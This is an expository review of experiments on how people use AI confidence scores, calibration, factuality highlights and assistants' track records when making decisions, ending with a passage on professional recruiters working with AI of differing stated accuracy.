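Developers can correct a classifier's scores after training. One method, isotonic regression, uses cases with known answers to estimate how often answers with each score are right, then replaces the score with that estimate. If answers scored 90% are right 70% of the time, their score becomes 70%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* to cut the expected calibration error of a rain-forecasting network from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, while its accuracy hardly changed, at just under 80%. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so it can correct scores that are too high or too low but not scores that are higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

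### Following confident predictions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment on whether people use these scores, in which 72 people predicted incomes with help from an AI system. Participants were more willing to follow the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. Explanations of individual predictions did not noticeably change this pattern.

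Zhang and colleagues separately examined whether a person and an AI made better decisions together, and found that showing the AI's confidence was not enough. They point out that the person also needs knowledge that makes up for the model's errors.

Suppose half of an AI's answers have a confidence score of 95% and half have a score of 60%, and both scores are calibrated. A reviewer follows the AI on the first half and keeps her own answers on the second. If she is right 70% of the time on both halves, her final answers are 82.5% accurate, compared with 77.5% if she always followed the AI. But the cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for her. If she is right 85% of the time on the first half and 55% on the second, her own average is still 70%, but the same policy gives her only 75%, which is less than the 77.5% she would get by always following the AI.

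She responds to the scores the same way in both examples, but her own accuracy on the cases marked 60% differs, and she can't learn that accuracy from the score.

### Confidence compared with accuracy

People often see a system's overall accuracy alongside its confidence in each prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin tested the two together, using the speed-dating task and two-part design of Yin's earlier experiments. They compared eight groups, varying the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its observed accuracy on the first twenty tasks (55% or 95%), and its confidence scores (all low or all high).

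On the last twenty tasks, the model's predictions were the same for every group. The table shows how much each figure affected people on those tasks as Cohen's d, the difference between the high and low groups divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
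|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions were correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | None detected | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | None detected | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Trust rating | None detected | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.77 |

People thought a more confident model was more likely to be right, but didn't follow it more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also think people's belief that the model is right may have to pass a threshold before it changes their behaviour. If a participant switches to the model's answer only when she thinks it is at least 75% likely to be right, raising her belief from 60% to 67% won't affect her answer.

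The effect on belief may be partly an artefact of how belief was measured. Participants stated their belief as a number between 0 and 1 just after seeing a confidence score on the same scale, so some may have used the score as a starting point.

The experiment doesn't contradict the finding of Zhang and colleagues, because it compared people whose model was generally confident with people whose model was generally unconfident. Someone with an unconfident model could still have followed its 0.8 predictions more than its 0.5 ones, and the comparison between groups wouldn't show this. The three figures also varied by different amounts. Observed accuracy differed by 40 percentage points between groups and stated accuracy by 30, while the two ranges of confidence scores met at 0.8.

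Participants had good reason to take an observed accuracy of 55% seriously, although Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people relied too heavily on a score from only twenty tasks. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 55% or lower on twenty random tasks only about 1% of the time. The score was misleading because the researchers had chosen the tasks to produce it. On the last twenty tasks, the model was right 80% of the time and participants alone were right only 63% of the time, so those who followed the model less because of its low score probably lost accuracy.

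### Scores that are too high or too low

If people respond to confidence scores, misleading scores should worsen their decisions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* by asking 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Scores on individual photographs varied by up to 15 points around the group's average.

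Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the AI, then judged thirty more. They never learned whether any answer was right. After the practice, only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right. They had little way to tell, because their only evidence was how often the AI agreed with them, and people working alone judged only 65% of these photographs correctly.

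The misleading scores still changed what people did. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 57% of the time if its scores were calibrated, 70% if its scores were overconfident and 40% if they were underconfident. The next table converts the reported rates into answers per thirty photographs. It assumes each rate is a share of either all the photographs the AI got right or all those it got wrong, which is the reading that fits the reported gains in accuracy.

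| AI's average confidence | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | Gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | 5.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 5.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 60% (underconfident) | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

With the overconfident AI, people accepted about one more wrong answer and no more right ones. With the underconfident AI, they missed about two right answers and accepted no fewer wrong ones. In both cases they lost around 40% of the benefit they would have had from calibrated scores.

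Higher confidence added only wrong switches, which is odd because a general willingness to follow the AI should have added right ones too. The cause may be which photographs had the highest scores. Li and colleagues matched the calibrated AI's average confidence to its overall accuracy, which doesn't ensure that each score matches the accuracy of the predictions given that score. The three sets of scores could therefore have differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, as well as in their averages.

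In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people before the practice whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice photograph and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of people with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly, which mostly shows that they remembered what they had read.

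The warning made people with the overconfident AI more careful, and their switch rate fell from 70% to 46%. They accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy improved by about as much as without the warning. They also rated their trust in the AI's predictions at 4.4 out of 7, down from 5.2, although the predictions were no less accurate.

People seem to have treated any mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a fault in the AI, instead of adjusting its scores to correct for it. The warning about the overconfident AI could by itself explain why people followed that AI too rarely. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, so anyone who took 20 points off every score would have overcorrected. But people warned about the underconfident AI were given the example of an AI that claims 70%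 and is right 90% of the time, and the same reasoning should have made them follow it much more. Their switch rate hardly changed, and their trust in its predictions also fell.

Misleading confidence may also affect how people judge themselves. In another randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers aligned with the AI's. If this happens to a reviewer who decides by comparing her confidence with the AI's, the two are no longer independent.

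Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that people could make more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This makes sense if people would otherwise follow the AI too little, because an inflated score brings them closer to the right amount. But it would also lead people who already follow the AI too much to follow it even more, and it would stop working if people learned to discount the score.

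### Whether calibrating a model changes what people do

Nizri and colleagues used scores from real neural networks, before and after correcting them with isotonic regression, rather than invented scores like those shown with the city photographs. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Participants in both experiments judged twenty cases, learned the outcome after each one, and rated their trust in the system.

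Calibration had no detectable effect on trust. With calibration, the correlation between the system's predictions and people's ratings rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. Nizri and colleagues conclude that calibrating a model doesn't necessarily lead people to base their decisions on it.

But a correlation can't detect the main effect that miscalibration should have. If every rain forecast were ten points too high and people became equally readier to cancel, they would cancel too often, but the correlation would stay the same. The experiment with city photographs did find an effect from a ten-point difference, because it measured how often people followed the AI and whether they were right to. The original scores also weren't far off (their expected calibration error was 8.9 points for rain and 6.4 for loans), and each version of the forecasts had only 30 or 35 participants.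 The study could therefore easily have missed a real effect on behaviour.

Nizri and colleagues also tried to correct for the way people distort percentages. They applied an approximate inverse of the probability weighting function, so that the figure people perceived would be close to the calibrated one. With their settings, a calibrated 80% appears as about 94%, and a calibrated 20% as about 13%. In both experiments, people's ratings followed these adjusted predictions more closely than they followed the unadjusted calibrated ones.

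This doesn't establish that people made better decisions. The adjustment moves most predictions towards 0% or 100%, and people may respond more consistently to extreme figures, which would raise the correlation even if they didn't distort percentages. When one group saw the adjusted figures with randomly chosen outcomes, their ratings followed the figures less closely, so people noticed whether the predictions came true. But this doesn't explain why the adjusted figures did better than the calibrated ones. The adjusted figures are also deliberately miscalibrated, so someone who tracked the outcomes might start to correct for the adjustment.

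### Learning to reinterpret a score

A person who sees enough outcomes could in principle learn how accurate the AI is at each confidence score, as isotonic regression does. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do this. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's prediction of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest ten per cent. Participants judged whether the AI was correct, received feedback immediately, and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The fifty trials took about nine minutes in total.

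There were in fact equal numbers of dots of each colour. Participants had no real evidence of their own, so they could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its correctness. The AI was right half the time, so people who always accepted or always rejected its answers would score about 50%.

Each participant had one of four versions of the AI. The scores for right and wrong answers came from two bell curves, measured on the log-odds scale explained below. The curves overlapped so little that someone who knew them could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time in any version. The table shows the middle of each curve as a percentage, along with people's accuracy in the first and last ten trials.

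| AI version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best rule | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The two curves imply that answers marked 60% were right about 96% of the time in the standard version and about 1% of the time in the overconfident one. So even the standard scores weren't strictly calibrated, and people had to learn that scores slightly above 50% were nearly always good enough.

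People corrected almost completely for scores that were too high or too low, doing nearly as well as the standard group. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. People with the reversed AI began below chance because they trusted its high scores. They improved by as many percentage points as the standard group but still finished far behind it.

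Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how this learning might work. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and higher chances have positive log-odds. The model assumes that people convert the AI's score into a belief as follows:

log-odds of belief = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the AI's score

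Someone with a baseline trust of 0 and a sensitivity of 1 takes every score at face value. Higher baseline trust raises all her beliefs, and higher sensitivity makes her respond more to differences between scores. If her sensitivity is negative, she treats high scores as bad signs.

After each trial, the model compares the belief with what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

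error = outcome − belief

change in baseline trust = learning rate × error

change in sensitivity = learning rate × error × log-odds of the AI's score

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward. Each person has four learning rates, because baseline trust and sensitivity can change at different speeds, and either can change faster after right answers than after wrong ones.

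On average, people started with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. Someone with those values would take a score of 60% to mean a 71% chance of being right. If the overconfident AI gives her an answer with that score and it turns out to be wrong, the error is −0.71. With the average learning rates for that AI's group (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity), her baseline trust falls to about 0.27 and her sensitivity barely changes, so she would take the next 60% score to mean a 63% chance.

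By the end, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for people with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for those with the underconfident one. Sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every version except the reversed one. With those values, a person would take a 60% score from the overconfident AI to mean about a 32% chance of being right, and a 90% score about a 99% chance. The model correctly predicted 75% of people's individual judgements, so it describes the general course of learning better than particular choices.

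Judging by the learning rates, people seem to have learned most from the most informative events. Their trust changed faster after wrong answers than after right ones with the overconfident AI, and faster after right answers with the underconfident AI. Li and Steyvers describe this as strategic, but they estimated the rates separately for each version, after the fact. The same pattern could appear if people learned by some other rule that this model only approximates.

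### Why reversed scores were harder

The reversed scores contained as much information as the standard ones, because subtracting each from 100 gives the standard score. Yet 44% of the people with the reversed AI were right less than about 60% of the time in the last twenty trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

According to the fitted model, the people who failed ended with a sensitivity close to zero, meaning they had come to ignore the scores but not to treat high ones as a bad sign. Those who succeeded reached an average sensitivity of −2.15. Both groups had started out expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy.

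Li and Steyvers explain the difference by how fast people updated their sensitivity. After wrong answers, the successful group updated theirs more than 30 times faster. But Li and Steyvers had grouped people by how well they learned, so this describes the difference more than it explains why some people learned faster. Some may have considered that the scores might be backwards and tested this, which would be a sudden insight rather than the gradual adjustment the model assumes. Others might have learned it with another fifty trials.

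Fully reversed scores are probably rare, but partial reversals are more plausible. A system could be most confident on an unusual kind of fault because it misses the details that make the fault unusual. A reviewer who had learned to subtract ten points from every score would still misjudge those cases. To correct for this, the reviewer would have to notice that the scores fail for that kind of fault.

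### Learning without quick feedback

The dots task made learning unusually easy. People got immediate feedback on every judgement, and half of the AI's answers were wrong, so they saw about 25 errors in fifty trials, over nine minutes. A system with 90% accuracy would make only about five errors in as many trials. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers were also far apart, so people could see a pattern after a few trials.

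A smaller distortion takes much longer to find. Suppose the reviewer's system averages 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time, as the overconfident AI was in the city experiment. With an ordinary statistical test, she would need about 140 reports with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At two confirmed causes a week, collecting them would take well over a year, and the developer might replace the system before then.

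She also wouldn't learn the outcomes of a random set of reports. Engineers are more likely to reinvestigate a fault if someone doubted the report or the machine failed again, so the outcomes she sees would include too many of the system's errors. She might conclude that its scores were too high when they were about right. Errors in reports that everybody accepted could stay hidden, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

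Nobody in the dots experiment returned a week later, so it can't show whether people would remember their correction or wrongly apply it to another system. The participants also had no opinion of their own to compare with the AI's. The reviewer can read the records, so she might spot a misleading score long before she has seen 140 outcomes. But if she and the system tend to make the same mistakes, its confident errors will look right to her, and checking them against her own judgement will make her trust the scores more.

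## Scores and track records of language models

A classifier gives one answer, such as "the supplier's part is at fault", and one probability that the answer is right. A language model can make dozens of claims in a single fault report, and it writes fluently whether or not they are true.

### Why text is hard to score

Suppose each claim in a fault report has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A report with ten claims has about a 60% chance of being entirely right. A developer could therefore label the same system 95% accurate by counting claims or 60% accurate by counting reports. Neither figure shows which claims are wrong or how serious the errors are, and a wrong date matters less to a reviewer than a wrong cause.

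Someone has to split a text into claims before counting them. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) shows that human annotators and language models do this inconsistently, for example when a text mentions "her car" without making clear whose car it is. The way they split the text can change its score. If only the date is wrong in "the part failed on 3 March and cut off 200 customers", the sentence scores 0% as a single claim, 50% if the failure and its effect count separately, and 67% if the date is a third claim. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, calls judging open-ended text a "non-trivial challenge". The tests it lists rely on human annotators, automated fact-checkers or other language models, all of which make mistakes.

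Readers also form an impression from the writing. Clear, detailed prose is often a sign of careful work in a colleague's report, but a much weaker one in a language model's, because the model can easily produce such prose on any subject.

### Scores and highlights beside the text

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) tested scores on separate parts of an answer. The 104 participants, who all worked at the same technology company as the researchers, read an answer about which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. About half of it was wrong. The researchers wrote both the answer and its factuality scores, which showed how well each part agreed with a Wikipedia paragraph that participants were to treat as true.

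Participants saw the plain answer first, then six versions with scores. Two versions coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, two highlighted only the parts that scored below 0.5, and two printed the scores as numbers. In each pair, one version scored single words and the other scored phrases. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the system rose from 2.6 for the plain answer to between 3.2 and 3.6 with scores. Participants found three of the four coloured versions easier to check than the plain answer, but the printed numbers didn't reliably make checking easier.

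Trust in the system rose even though it had just got half its answer wrong. This is reasonable if people were rating the system together with a checker that had caught its errors. But the checker was perfect only because the researchers had written its scores by hand. A real checker would miss some errors and flag some correct phrases.

Average trust rose to 3.4 when the researchers added numbered references to the source, and to 3.2 when they highlighted the passages that the answer drew on. In both cases, however, participants' ratings of how easy the answer was to check fell from 4.3 to 3.8.

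Do and colleagues think the scores helped people calibrate their trust. The 17 participants who had thought the plain answer was accurate lowered their trust after seeing the scores, while the other 87 raised theirs. Some of this change would probably have happened without the scores, because people who start with unusually high ratings tend to give more moderate ones later. Participants didn't have to accept or reject anything, so the study can't show whether scores would stop someone from passing on the false half of an answer.

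In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether answers were right. Language models had highlighted the facts in each question and the places where the answer used them. The highlights helped people with limited time to recognise right answers, but also tended to convince them that wrong answers were right. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that marking the doubtful parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Those people may have become more cautious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

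Quality scores for machine translation are harder to weigh, because the user often can't read the output. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked people who didn't know the target language to decide whether a translation was good enough to share, first without and then with feedback on its quality. Highlighting the errors did not reliably improve their decisions, perhaps because they couldn't tell how much each error mattered. A language model's written explanation of the quality did improve them. People did best with a table of questions that let them compare the answers implied by the original with those implied by the translation.

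### Confidence as a number and in words

A system can also show one confidence figure for a whole answer, but people disagree about what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs in which a medical answer came with a confidence label or percentage. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. The chance that an answer is right and the share of it that is right can differ greatly. If 85% of a system's claims are right on average, and errors are independent, a ten-claim report has only about a 20% chance of being entirely right.

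Several interviewees said they would use the figure to decide how much checking to do, a sensible use that a switch fraction wouldn't capture. But in a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people who check answers mostly look elsewhere or inspect the sources, and seldom use the AI's own confidence.

Their experiment, with 5,151 people, compared several displays of confidence and sources with no display. The answers, some right and some wrong, were about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The displays had a small effect on people's impressions before they learned whether the answer was right, and none afterwards. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the display. Interviewees had predicted that a confident mistake would badly damage their trust in a chatbot, and one said he would probably stop using AI. The experiment found little sign of such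 a strong reaction, though a single answer from an unfamiliar chatbot may not provoke one.

The wording of a model's answer can also signal uncertainty. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a first-person phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and were right more often. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Warren and colleagues point out that people differ widely in how they interpret words such as "very confident".

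By default, a model's wording may not reflect how confident it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) measured a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then showed people only the answer and an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Without a score to go by, people were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although these were no more accurate. People's estimates improved in both accuracy and ability to distinguish right from wrong answers when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence.

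### Expert players and their AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced quiz players working with language models. The 23 players formed nine teams and competed in two tournaments alongside 16 AI agents, which other people had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert question writers had made the questions hard for both people and AI.

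On one type of question, an AI teammate could answer without the players reviewing its answer first, and its mistakes could cost the team points. Players could mute the AI for the rest of the game, and its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether players muted it. One team immediately asked to mute its AI after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

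Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Overall, teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how each AI would perform. In 73% of cases, they muted later than such a person would have, but this wasn't necessarily a mistake, since they had to see some errors before they could know an AI was unreliable.

On the other type of question, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. Teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for someone who always knew which AI to pick.

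The confidence scores contributed little to this success. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams changed their answers. Agreement between AIs accounted for 55% of the decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35%, and confidence scores for 2%. Decisions based on the players' knowledge were right 92% of the time, compared with 52% for those based on confidence. Different people had built the agents, so the agents' scores weren't on a common scale. On one question, an agent gave the wrong answer, carbon, with 93% confidence, while another gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%.

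Agreement was a better guide than confidence but could also mislead. If a team's first answer was wrong and one AI had made the same mistake, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. With practice, teams got better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed, improving from 27% to 75% of cases over successive rounds.

### Assistants that are always right or always wrong

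The quiz players kept finding out how well their AI teammates were doing, but people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know may never learn whether the answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much feedback on accuracy matters.

Participants answered thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's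 first answer.

The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all students. Those who received feedback learned the right answer after every conversation. In the first two experiments, the final question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer. The table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer to the final question.

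| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3, hint only | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3, hint only | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |

With feedback, people followed an assistant with a perfect record far more than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because the researchers chose at random who received feedback.

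The 67% who followed the previously reliable assistant all got a wrong answer, but they had good reason to follow it. It had been right all four times before, including twice when they had been confidently wrong. Their own confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. By Fok and Weld's standard, it was appropriate to follow the assistant because they could expect it to do better than they would.

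The experiments also made a bad assistant unusually hard to recognise without feedback. The assistant agreed with each person on two of the first four questions, whatever its record, so people could judge it only by its arguments. In ordinary use, a model that is always wrong would keep contradicting a knowledgeable user, who might then notice that it is unreliable.

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with people who received no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted several false arguments were no warier of the assistant in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

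People also seem to need some initial confidence to resist false arguments. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 90% confident in their first answer, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When people were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People usually consult an AI about questions they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest.

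Even people who knew that the assistant was unreliable sometimes followed it. In the first experiment, people rated the assistant that had always been wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its final answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their minds by chance, because they were so unsure of this question. If they had trusted the record completely, they would have rejected its answer every time.

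The arguments themselves also persuaded people. In the third experiment, 42% of people adopted the assistant's final answer after a conversation, compared with 17% of those who saw only the hint. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but the researchers didn't vary it at random, so it may not have caused people to agree. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, but few of them claimed advanced knowledge, so this may not apply to specialists.

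The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who also had to argue for an assigned answer. All 263 decision-makers were recruited online and received feedback. Across all five conversations, people finished with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. In the final conversation, they finished with the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often knew little about the questions, and their explanations may have undermined a good record. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

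Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. The AI won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with someone, before it had any track record, but it was arguing for the truth in most of them. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers hadn't planned in advance, a perfect record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%. So although people start with a lot of trust, they may also gain some.

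Participants also struggled to explain the assistant's errors. An assistant with a bad record had been told to mislead them, but after the first experiment they thought it was about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes.

These results concern only track records, because participants never saw an accuracy score. A label saying that the assistant was usually wrong might have protected people who got no feedback, but Jones and colleagues didn't test this. Participants also earned nothing for being right, and few real assistants are wrong every time.

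### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell whether an AI is right can also decline to answer, as when a reviewer marks a fault as unexplained. Most experiments on advice don't offer this option, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people used it.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, the language model they used, almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%.

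In the later experiments, some people earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the last two experiments, one where people had to ask for the AI's answer and one where it appeared automatically.

| AI's answer | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
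| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With money at stake and the AI available on request, people answered 16% of all six questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, so they lost about 36 cents in total. People without AI lost about three cents. Money made people more careful, and they asked for the AI's answer 4.5 times on average instead of 5.3. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with access to AI were far more confident in their answers. Without money at stake, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

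Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants received no accuracy score or feedback, so they didn't know that. Someone who expects an AI to be right more than half the time should answer rather than decline when the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one. The experiments show that people will use an AI they know nothing about to answer questions they could have declined. To show that AI has lowered people's standard for answering, a study would have to measure how accurate participants expected the AI to be, or compare it with a human source they trusted equally.

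Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with the usual finding that people give too little weight to advice. The situations are quite different, because most of these participants had no answer of their own to defend. The AI's errors also depended on which model was used. Three newer models the researchers tried often got these questions right, although all three failed on the hardest one.

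### Labels that name the source

People who don't know how accurate an AI is may judge it by the kind of source it is. A label such as "AI" or "expert" doesn't show how accurate the source is, so readers have to estimate that from what they believe about AI or experts in general. The same "AI" label could describe a system that is right 60% of the time or one that is right 95% of the time.

In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) separated the effect of source labels from the effect of writing style. For each of eight personal-finance problems, they produced three versions of the advice, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum post. All three gave the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. Each of the 285 participants read advice on four problems, with correct,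 wrong or no labels, and rated it on ten questions.

Even without labels, people preferred the expert's style to the AI's on eight of the ten questions. The differences were small to moderate (Cohen's d up to 0.60), and correct labels added little to them. Wrong labels had a larger effect. People rated the AI-style advice higher for overall quality and for how well it fitted the person's situation when its label named a human source (d = 0.42 for both). Ratings of the expert-style advice changed little with its label.

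So much of the expertise people saw in the source came from how the advice was written. Advice in the expert style was more structured and explained its principles, and a developer could instruct a language model to write that way without improving its advice. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that AI systems could adopt this style to narrow the gap in ratings, but the style would also make poor advice look better.

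An accuracy score can be tested against outcomes, but it doesn't necessarily override people's beliefs about the source. In an experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues, an accuracy rate sometimes helped an algorithm less than it helped an estate agent. Kapadia and colleagues didn't give an accuracy rate for any of their sources, and they measured what participants said they would do with the advice, not what they did with their money.

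## Professionals, systems in use and pooled results

Most of the experiments so far tested laypeople on tasks they had just learned. Someone like the reviewer, who has investigated faults for years, has more knowledge to check an AI system's answers against. She may also be more confident in her own opinion, and she has a queue of reports to get through.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on applicants' mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

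Three groups saw an AI's recommendation on each candidate, and a fourth had no AI. Before starting, each group with an AI read its true accuracy, which was more than 99% for one group, about 85% for another and about 75% for the third. Everyone judged four applications alone and eight more with whatever help their group had, and learned after each one whether they were right. The results come from the other 32 applications, which had no feedback. The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and its figures come from Dell'Acqua's statistical estimates.

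| Stated accuracy of the AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with the 85% AI than with the 75% one. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). A second measure, on a scale from 1 to 10, combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The group with the weaker AI averaged 7.4 and the group with the better AI 7.2, a difference at the edge of conventional significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Recruiters can score higher on this measure by being more confident in their correct decisions, without making more correct decisions.

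The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters with no AI, while those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with none. The two AI groups therefore differed because the weaker AI slowed recruiters down. It is unclear how they used the extra time, because the number of sections they opened in each application did not differ reliably between groups.

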